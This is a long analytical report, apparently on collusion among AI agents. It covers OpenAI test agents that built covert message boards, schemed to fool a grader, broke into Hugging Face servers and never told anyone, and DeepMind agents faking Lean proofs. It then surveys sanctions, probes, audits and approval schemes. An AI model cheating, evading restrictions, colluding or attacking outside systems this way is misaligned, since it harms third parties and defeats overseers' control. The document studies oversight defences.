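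Some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved because the named flaw cannot reveal the code. The test's makers did not intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board.

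On July 8, an agent posted the first message on the main board, asking for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed signs of other agents. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### A grader that did not exist

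Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right code for any task. Submitting these codes would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI was not using a grader that checked how the codes were obtained. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained improperly.

Most of the agents' later actions were attempts to learn about this imaginary grader or to fool it. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about how the grading worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help peers.

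These agents cheated even though they expected their work to be checked. Expecting a check gave them a reason to cheat on a much larger scale, because a correct code was no longer enough. People who expect a check are usually more careful.

### Division of labour

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder, whose budget was running out, gave the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

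The agents also made rules for themselves. They named an owner for each shared resource, announced holds, and let others veto a plan. Once, a file went missing and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

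The rules did not always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, received no vetoes, and proceeded. Some agents complained that others were ignoring their holds. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one of them acted on a signature without checking it.

Nobody had asked the agents to organise themselves this way, and OpenAI had tried to prevent the contact that made it possible. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent could have reached, partly because an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so only the others can use what happens next. But the group never found a general way to fool the grader in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction.

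### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One agent announced such an experiment and never posted again, and the others warned against repeating it. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

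That remark suggests that the volunteers gave up less than it seems. Many had already seen their code by improper means and believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing. If it ends its run, it loses 0.02 passes on average. If the experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting 300 other agents pass, the others gain 0.3 passes on average. The agent would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass only a tenth as much as its own.

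An agent's behavior when helping requires a sacrifice is a better test of its commitment to the group. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself. It then estimated that the attempt would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its own task in more than 20%, and it cancelled minutes before submitting. Another agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent mentioned fairness in its reasoning and seems to have given in, although the investigators did not confirm that it did.

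Agents also shared a great deal when doing so took little effort. They posted discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some left notes for others as their runs ended. Explicit trades were rare. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Training with subagents may have taught the models some of this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover causes.

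### Reasons for continuing

On July 11, one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% took part, some only briefly. OpenAI reports that its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

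The agents understood their task. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for misunderstanding, agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, and none concluded that it was part of the test. One agent reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An agent's stated reason is not always the real one. In Laurmaa's experiment, the agent never mentioned the teammates who had influenced it, whereas here at least one agent did cite its peers. The agents may also have continued without peers to cite, since single agents facing impossible tasks had tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions as early as May.

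Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen access. The group enforced a limit at least once. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first obeyed. Both treated the other agents as the authority on what was allowed.

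### No report to people

None of the agents told a person what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. One decided reporting was not its task. Another noted there was no user to notify. None of them looked for a way to reach somebody.

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alarm led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using another improvised board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic brought down a shared internal service. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, the company made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and another board appeared the next day.

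OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the importance of the messages between agents. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on July 13 without knowing whose they were, and made the break-in public on July 16. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. In this case, observing the agents was easier than understanding what they were doing, and OpenAI's oversight failed mainly in understanding.

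The investigators also found the agents hard to understand. There was far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also altered the records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the board. The figures for motives are rougher, and there may have been more refusals than the one described above.

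### An earlier message board on a public wiki

In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German wiki for programmers in the same way. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. According to Clark's *Import AI 472*, the agents' task involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read pages but not write on them. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

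Clark dates this activity to mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated. Within days of the first report, Fortune (2026) counted 12 more websites that the agents had reached.

The wiki shows that the July board was not a one-off or limited to hacking tests. But both groups of agents came from one company and may have had similar training, so they aren't two independent cases. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents, which are better evidence that the behaviour is general.

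### One hundred agents and 71 problems

Google DeepMind gave its agents the means to communicate from the start. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some were easy, and some were open problems. According to tbreak, a technology site, all the agents had the same weights and core instructions, which described them as peers at a scientific conference. They were assigned different fields of mathematics.

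The agents could post on a public board, write to one another privately and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The agents' instructions required genuine proofs and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected". The first accepted proof of a problem closed that problem to all other agents.

In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one of them found a way to make the grader accept a fake proof. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, explains that the grader did not fully check whether a proof established the intended statement. Because the library published each fake along with the real proofs, agents that read it to study good technique learned how to cheat. About 27 minutes later, the grader had accepted fakes for all 34 remaining problems.

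Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

- exploiters (9%) used the trick despite their instructions
- converts (5%) held back at first and then used it too
- whistleblowers (24%) refused to use it and protested
- unaware agents (62%) kept working on real proofs and never noticed

Of the 100 agents, only 38 knew about the trick, and 24 of those (63%) refused to use it. The 63% is a better measure of how these agents reacted to cheating than the 24% of all agents who refused. But it may overstate how often the other 62 would have refused, because agents that check others' proofs closely enough to notice a fake may be more careful than the rest.

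### Why some cheated and others protested

One agent that started cheating had taken the warning about detection seriously until it saw fake proofs pass. It then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others that started cheating had been working honestly on a problem when a cheating agent closed it with a fraction of the effort. As fewer problems remained open, agents had less to gain from staying honest.

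OpenAI's agents believed in a check that did not exist and went to great lengths to defeat it, while DeepMind's converts wrongly stopped believing in a check that their instructions had promised. A warning seems to affect agents only while they believe it, and even then some may put their effort into avoiding detection.

No one had told the whistleblowers to police the others. One, prover-beta, examined the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, and stopped work until somebody restored order. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the trick worked but did not use it in any submission. It posted a public warning, reported the fault and quit. By then, according to its message, all the problems were gone. A third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the agents that cheated and reopen the problems.

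The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that complaints went to a feedback channel that the agents believed reached the organisers directly. Nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards. The agents could not remove or dispute a fake proof themselves, so the 24 whistleblowers did not save any of the 34 problems. Some of the converts also suggested ways to repair the grader, so an agent that reports a fault may also be exploiting it.

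The attack on Hugging Face was collusion, because it harmed both OpenAI and an outside company. The cheating in DeepMind's study is less clearly collusion. Some exploiters shared their methods, but they were competing for the same problems, and the method spread largely because the library published it.

### The two cases compared

| | **OpenAI's agents** | **DeepMind's agents** |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted communication** | None | Public board, private messages and shared library |
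| **Incentives** | Each had its own task, and a general way to cheat would help them all | Each accepted proof closed a problem to the others |
| **Who knew** | The roughly 1,200 agents on the board knew of the cheating, and those in the attack often recognised that it was out of bounds | 38 of 100 knew of the trick |
| **Who objected** | One known refusal, a few agents that set themselves limits, and no report to people | 24 refused and protested, to other agents or to the organisers |
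| **What people could see** | Security alarms and an outage, whose importance OpenAI missed | Messages, proofs and complaints, but nobody read the complaints in time |

### Whether open channels explain the difference

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that DeepMind's researchers argue from this contrast that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and that developers should offer attractive channels that people can monitor. They point out that the channels that spread the trick also let honest agents discover it and organise against it.

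The first part of the argument has good support, since OpenAI's agents built message boards in May, June and July although they were not supposed to have any. But isolation could still be useful. Tens of thousands of agents took ExploitGym in July, and even if there were only 20,000, at most 6% of them used the main board. If OpenAI had completely closed off the means of contact, the other agents might never have mattered.

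The second part, that open channels produce whistleblowers, is much less certain. OpenAI's unauthorised board was also open to its agents, who could read one another's messages, see the attack taking shape and post objections. At least one veto worked. If seeing what their peers were doing were enough, the July group should have produced many more objectors. People weren't watching DeepMind's agents more closely at the time, either. But DeepMind's agents had somewhere to send a complaint, while OpenAI's agents knew of no such place, so the complaint channel may have mattered more than the board or the library.

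Selection may explain much of the difference. Most of the agents on OpenAI's board had got there by looking for a way around their restrictions. The investigation covered only agents that had used the board, so it would have missed any that saw signs of the others and stayed away. DeepMind counted all 100 of its agents. If it had studied only those that used the trick, it would have found 14 cheats and no whistleblowers. But selection cannot explain all of the difference. OpenAI's agents had joined the board to cheat on a test, and more than 90% of those present went on to attack another company, which was a new and more serious step.

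The incentives also differed. A fake proof took a problem away from every honest agent, so DeepMind's whistleblowers had their own interests to protect. On OpenAI's board, one agent's success did not hurt the others, and a method that worked for one might work for all. Rivalry could therefore explain the protests at DeepMind. It also led some honest agents to start cheating, because they were losing problems to cheats. DeepMind could separate these effects by letting several agents get credit for the same problem and seeing whether the protests stop.

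The models and their instructions also differed. OpenAI's main model had been trained to persist and collaborate, and it ran with light, generic instructions. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions from its coding product, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the experiment does not show which mattered. But if such changes can reduce break-ins more than a hundredfold, they could easily hide any effect of the channels.

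DeepMind's agents also had less time. They cheated for about half an hour, whereas OpenAI's had several days to develop habits, rules and leaders. A longer run might have produced more converts or a more effective resistance. One of the whistleblowers also guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' honesty, and agents that suspect a test may protest more than they would during ordinary work.

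According to The Next Web, the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so the split is unlikely to be a fluke. But each of these differences from OpenAI's case may have been present in every run. To find out how open channels affect agents' behaviour, researchers would need to give the same model the same problems with and without permitted channels, and with and without someone to complain to. They would then need to count cheats and objectors among all the agents, including those that never contacted another agent.

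### Cooperation and checking that nobody assigned

OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and no shared reward, but they faced the same obstacle and became a team. Something similar could happen with the engineer's writer, reviewer and deployer if they all ran into the same impossible requirement, such as a test that no correct code can pass. Each would benefit from a way around it, however carefully she had separated their goals. She would do better to remove the requirement, or let the agents report that they can't meet it, than to rely on that separation.

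DeepMind's agents were copies of one model, yet some cheated and others refused, which suggests that a reviewer won't always share the writer's faults. A difference in history or assigned field may be enough to make one copy object to what another does. But the engineer can't rely on this, because very few agents on OpenAI's board objected to a far more serious offence. If she wants her agents to check one another, she has to assign some of them to do it, and someone has to read their complaints before the release goes out.

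## Reporting, sanctions and detection inside groups of agents

Competition authorities have long had to persuade cartel members to report one another. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices over many years. MAN, another member of the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel to the Commission. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts anti-collusion measures into five families and suggests a version of each for AI agents.

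| | Among people | Among AI agents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Fines, bans from bidding, prison | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | A new copy replaces the punished agent |
| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Immunity for the first to confess | A reward for the first agent to report | Agents file false reports |
| **Monitoring and auditing** | Statistical checks on bids, audits | Logs of messages and actions, random audits | Agents learn to avoid whatever the monitor measures |
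| **Market design** | Sealed bids | Less information about other agents, changing partners | Honest agents also find it harder to cooperate |
| **Governance** | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate teams to run and oversee agents, staged release, an off switch held by people | People cannot review so many decisions |

Most of the ideas on the right are proposals, though there is some evidence for sanctions. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), in which simple learning programs set prices for competing platforms and learned to keep them high. Chica and colleagues added a penalty for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as they raised it. Agents that run on language models usually receive no rewards while they work, so a company would have to penalize them by taking away tools, communication or access to valuable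 jobs.

The measures can interfere with one another. If an engineer limits what her agents can send, they may be unable to report collusion. If she renames them every day to prevent alliances, she loses track of which ones broke the rules.

### A reward for reporting first

Suppose the writer and the reviewer have agreed to approve each other's work without checking it, which would earn each of them 6 points over the next month. At the end of the month, there is a 20% chance that an audit exposes them and costs each of them 10 points. If both stay silent, each can expect:

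6 − 0.2 × 10 = 4

Immunity alone would not persuade either agent to report, because an agent that reports avoids the penalty but gives up the 6 points and ends up with 0. Suppose the engineer also gives 5 points to the first agent that reports. If both report, each has an equal chance of being first, and the slower one receives the full penalty. Each cell lists the writer's result first.

| | Reviewer silent | Reviewer reports |
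|---|---|---|
| **Writer silent** | 4, 4 | −10, 5 |
| **Writer reports** | 5, −10 | −2.5, −2.5 |

Each agent now does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Agents that foresee this have no reason to start colluding, because they can expect to lose 2.5 points each if they do.

A reward can work even if nobody collects it. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. The first seller to cut its price gets a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the other sellers then cut their prices to punish it. Because the guarantee protects the first seller from this punishment, each seller has a reason to cut first. In theory, prices return to the competitive level without any payment.

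These schemes assume that an agent knows it is colluding. An agent that learned to match prices without any notion of an agreement would not know it had anything to report. A reward would also have done little to help DeepMind's whistleblowers, who protested without one and failed because nobody read their complaints in time.

### False reports

Now suppose the writer and the reviewer are honest, but the writer accuses the reviewer anyway. If the engineer wrongly believes one false report in ten, the writer gains half a point on average at no risk. She could charge 1 point for every report she rejects, which makes a false report worth:

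0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4

That charge also discourages true reports, because she cannot confirm all of them. Suppose she accepts 70% of true reports, and the collusion ends whether or not she accepts the report. An agent whose partner stays silent can then expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2 points from reporting, but would get 4 by staying silent too. Raising the reward from 5 to 7 solves the problem in this example, since a true report is then worth 4.6 points and a false one −0.2. But if she cannot tell true reports from false ones, both earn the same on average, and no combination of reward and charge can encourage one without the other.

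A report is therefore useful to the engineer only if she can check it. Human whistleblowers can hand over emails and contracts, but an agent may offer only a summary or an estimate of how likely collusion is. Idowu and colleagues warn that the work of checking such claims could overwhelm the system. The engineer would do better to accept only reports that cite log entries the agents cannot alter.

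Colluding agents might also take turns reporting each other. With a reward of 7 and a penalty of 10, the pair loses 3 points each time. However, competition authorities often reduce the fine for the second cartel member to confess. If the engineer similarly halved the second agent's penalty, the pair would gain 2 points each time and could repeat this indefinitely. To prevent this, the reward must stay below the other agents' total penalty after any reductions.

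A one-time reward may also be too small if the other agents then refuse to work with the agent that reported them. One alternative is a separate agent that only detects collusion and is rewarded only for doing so. This agent has no partners to lose, but it has an incentive to report collusion that did not happen, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to invent errors.

### Open channels and graduated sanctions

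The Indian Express reports that DeepMind's researchers propose combining open, auditable channels with graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose collectively. Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher with each violation, so a mistaken first sanction does little damage.

The difficulty is that the cheating spread through the same kind of channels. DeepMind could have slowed the spread without closing any of them, because a second check before proofs were published in the shared library might have kept the fakes out. Private messages are harder to deal with, since a delay long enough to check them would also hold up ordinary work.

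Rules that agents set collectively can be no better than what the majority supports. In DeepMind's group, the agents that protested outnumbered those that cheated, although most agents had noticed nothing. On OpenAI's message board, the agents would probably have voted to approve the attack on Hugging Face, and they could have used graduated sanctions against the one agent known to have refused. People would have to set some rules in advance that the agents cannot vote to remove.

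### Written rules and enforced fines

More evidence supports sanctions imposed from outside the group. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested them in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two goods. The study builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival and the firms tended to divide the market between them.

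In the earlier experiment, the price of a good was 100 minus half its total output, and each unit cost 40 or 50 to make. The table shows what this implies for each firm. The last row uses the output that Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on, about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other.

| | Output of cheaper good | Output of other good | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition (Nash equilibrium)** | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
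| **Complete market division** | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| **Typical division in the earlier experiment** | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. The firms could not exchange messages, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. In the first, there were no rules. In the second, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program with fixed thresholds watched the firms' output and applied sanctions:

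- a public warning
- a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200
- suspension from the market for a number of rounds, such as five

Firms could work their way back to good standing, and a notice told them every round where they stood.

The study gives a condition for a sanction to deter. If *p* is the chance of the sanction and *S* is its cost, then:

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding

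With the figures above, complete market division earns a firm an extra 356 per round. A 35% fine takes 630 of the firm's 1,800, so it deters division only if the firm expects to be fined at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine lowers that threshold to 20%.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Markets with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Markets with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
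| **Average on a scale from 0 to 4** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made so little difference that chance could explain it, and with GPT-5 Mini the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The program issued 427 fines, almost five per market, so the reduction did not come from the threat of sanctions alone. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

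We can't conclude from this that buyers paid less, because the collusion scale measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, not prices. By that scale, the last row of the earlier table counts as severe collusion, although its price is lower than under competition. Profits fell by 16% under the sanctions, but the fines may account for some of that. The program also checked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure success, so firms may have learned to stay below its thresholds. A fourth condition, with notices but no fines, would show how much of the effect came from telling firms they were being monitored.

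### Who can suspend an agent

The enforcement program suspended firms 12 times and rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough. A fixed rule like this is predictable, and no firm could avoid it by arguing.

Giving other agents the power to suspend would be riskier. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one codebase, agents locked each other out over a disagreement about programming languages, and an official power to suspend would have made that easier. Agents would also have more reason to make false reports. A manager agent might instead protect a failing peer. Kahn points out that companies already let some agents assess others' work.

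Idowu and colleagues want people to be able to freeze the whole system or suspend particular agents immediately, but acknowledge that people cannot review millions of interactions a day. One way to combine speed with judgement is to let a program pause an agent briefly and have a person decide on any longer suspension. That person's targets should not depend on the agent. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team tuning agents for performance have no control over what triggers a sanction. On the engineer's team, a colleague with no stake in the release date might control suspensions.

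### Patterns that no single agent shows

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 5% chance on any night of skipping a safety check for some innocent reason. One skipped check is little evidence of a problem. If 15 or more agents skip it on the same night, something is probably wrong, because independent agents would do that only about once in 7,000 nights. Someone reading the records one at a time might miss the pattern, because each skip could have a plausible excuse.

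However, the 15 agents may not be colluding. Copies of one model might all skip the check because they read the same faulty file. According to Idowu and colleagues, the fundamental difficulty in monitoring agents is distinguishing coordination from a shared cause. They suggest replaying the events with some of the agents' messages removed. If the agents still skip the check, those messages were probably not the reason.

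Anderson similarly distinguishes misconduct that agents pass on to one another from misconduct that starts with something they have all read, such as a company's shared code. In the second case, there may be no suspicious messages to find. He recommends monitors that run on a different model family, since a monitor that runs on the same model might react to that material as the agents do.

A harmful project can also consist of harmless-looking parts. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage and got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting the campaign into innocuous tasks for different subagents. A monitor would have to examine the tasks together to recognize the campaign, but as of August 2026 Anderson knew of no monitoring protocol in use that followed more than one agent's record at a time.

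### Reading the models' activations

Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns an agent's activations into a score, to tell colluding agents from honest ones. The training examples came from committees of four agents that voted on questions in fields such as medicine and finance. In some runs, two of the four had instructions to steer the vote secretly.

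The researchers then combined the four scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so it can distinguish a suspicious pair from a single odd agent. If the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest is 2.0 and the difference is 1.7. If they are 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest is still 2.0 but the difference is 1.0.

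The results below are for the best of five methods. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Committees | Unfamiliar tasks | Card game with covert signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-32B** | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
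| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The card game result is the most impressive, because the text contained so few signs of collusion. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts, guided by examples of collusion from the committees, caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs. The unfamiliar tasks, which included sabotaging a code review and manipulating a share price, were harder for the probes.

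Picking the best method after testing makes the figures look better than a company could expect. For GPT-OSS-20B in the card game, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40, and a company wouldn't know beforehand which to use. Collusion is also harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with eight agents, two of them colluding, the best score on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

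A company would also need a low rate of false alarms. With Llama-3.1-70B on the unfamiliar tasks, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs caught 38% of collusive ones. If 100 of 10,000 runs were collusive, the company would get 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over time. A monitor would start with a score of 1 and multiply it by a factor each round, above 1 if the round looks suspicious and below 1 if it doesn't. If the factors average no more than 1 for honest groups, an honest group's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With the alarm set at 100, a group with a factor of 1.6 every round would trigger it in the tenth round, although no single round was remarkable. The researchers have worked out the method but have not yet tested it on a large scale.

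A more basic problem is that the probes were trained on agents instructed to collude. Rose and colleagues also recreated the experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which agents approved each other's work without the required evidence, though nobody had told them to. The best method scored 0.73 there, and three of the five did no better than guessing. The probes may detect agents that are following an instruction to deceive, and these agents had no such instruction. Some of them may have just judged the work badly.

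Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. The engineer could do this with open-weight models, but for agents from a cloud company she would have to rely on that company's monitoring.

### Copies and attribution

Sanctions deter little if an agent can escape its record. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, and that nobody has settled when the result counts as a new agent. Suppose a firm in the Cournot market faces a fine of 1,800 but could start again under a new name for 50. The fine would then cost it at most 50, far less than the 356 it gains from one round of market division.

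A company could limit new agents to low-value jobs during a probation period, so that a clean record takes time to earn. This would restrict honest newcomers too. The company could also attach the record to the person or organisation that runs the agent, since they are much harder to replace than the agent.

Even with stable identities, it may be unclear which agent to punish. The engineer could rerun the month in which her writer and reviewer approved each other's work, first with a fresh copy of the writer and then with a fresh copy of the reviewer. If the improper approvals stop only when she replaces the reviewer, she should punish the reviewer first. If they stop whichever agent she replaces, she can't use the test to divide the blame. If both agents run on the same model, the cause may be its training, so punishing one copy would leave every other copy unchanged.

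### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, which affected every copy at once. It also delayed its largest reinforcement-learning runs and brought forward work on alignment training. It promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control over model weights. It is also using more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning so it can step in sooner.

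Better isolation should make improvised message boards rarer, and better monitoring addresses OpenAI's failure to understand what it had seen. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so their success in finding the same behaviour in old records is little evidence of how they would handle a new kind. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Probes might help with such models, and OpenAI has the access to use them on its own models.

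An earlier alarm helps only if the people who receive it stop the test, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

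## Where people make the decisions

Stopping a test is a single decision, but a large group of agents at ordinary work produces far more decisions than people have time for. Human judgement can still enter in four ways:

- approval: a person agrees to an action before an agent takes it
- escalation: an agent decides that a case needs a person, and asks
- audit: a person checks some of the actions afterwards
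- stopping: a person halts the whole group

### Two hundred checks for 20,000 actions

Suppose the engineer's company grows to 1,000 agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions a day, such as releasing code, paying an invoice or deleting records. The company's reviewers can check 200 of these 20,000 actions properly, which is 1%. If every action needed approval, the agents could do only 1% of their work, so the company lets them go ahead and checks a random sample afterwards. If *k* of the day's actions are bad, the chance of finding at least one is:

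1 − 0.99ᵏ

That is about 10% for ten related bad actions and about 63% for 100. Both figures are for reviewers who recognise every bad action they read. If they recognise only seven in ten, the 63% falls to about 50%.

Random audits are better at finding repeated bad actions than a single disastrous one. If agents take the same ten bad actions every day, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 30 days, but by then the agents will have taken 300.

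Sorting the actions by stakes helps a great deal. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 actions are hard to undo or affect people outside the company, and eight of the ten bad ones are among them. The reviewers could then use 150 checks on those 500 and the other 50 on everything else. Sorting works well if a fixed rule does it, but much less well if the agents do.

| How reviewers choose the 200 actions | Chance of finding at least one of the ten |
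|---|---|
| **At random** | 10% |
| **By stakes, sorted by a fixed rule** | 94% |
| **By stakes, but agents label 5,000 actions as high-stakes** | 22% |
| **By stakes, but agents label all ten bad actions as routine** | 2.5% |

The last result is worse than not sorting at all, and it can happen even with an honest agent, because an agent that has overlooked a danger will also consider the action routine. The company should therefore define high stakes by what an action does, such as deleting data or spending above a limit, and have software apply the definition. Agents could move an action into the high-stakes group but not out of it, and their additions could have a separate share of the checks so that they don't crowd out the rest. The 50 random checks are still necessary, because an agent might split a large payment into several that fall below the limit.

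Reviewers must also choose between reading 200 scattered actions and reading everything ten agents did that day. If one agent took all ten bad actions, the scattered sample has a 10% chance of including at least one of them, while reading ten agents' whole days has a 1% chance of including that agent. But a reviewer who reads that agent's whole day sees all ten actions together, which may be the only way to recognise them as bad if each looks harmless by itself.

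### Requests that people approve without reading

Approval is the only one of the four that can prevent a particular bad action without relying on the agent's judgement, but it works only if people read the requests. According to the news site Forkast, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests. They may have read the requests and approved so many because most were fine. The engineer could test how carefully her colleagues read by slipping in some requests that they ought to refuse.

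Sending people fewer requests should help. Forkast reports that running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do, cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic also offers a mode in which a model decides what to approve. The model blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands but let through about 17% of overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted.

At those rates, on a day with ten bad actions, such a model would block about 80 harmless actions and eight bad ones. People could check all 88 and have 112 checks left for everything else. This is a much better use of their time than approving every request. But eight in ten is an average, and if the ten bad actions are all of the same kind, a model that misses one may miss them all.

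An approval also has to stay accurate as agents pass it to one another. The deployer might receive a message that the engineer has approved a release, even though she approved only an earlier version. Each approval should specify the exact action, expire after a while, and be kept in a record that the agents can read but not change.

### Act or ask, trust or oversee

With escalation, the agent decides when it needs a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a repeated game between one agent and one person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so oversight depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

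In one version, the agent and the person share a score. An unsafe action costs 50 points, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 points each. Suppose the agent's next action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that oversight always prevents the harm. The average scores for that step are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −5.1 | −0.2 |

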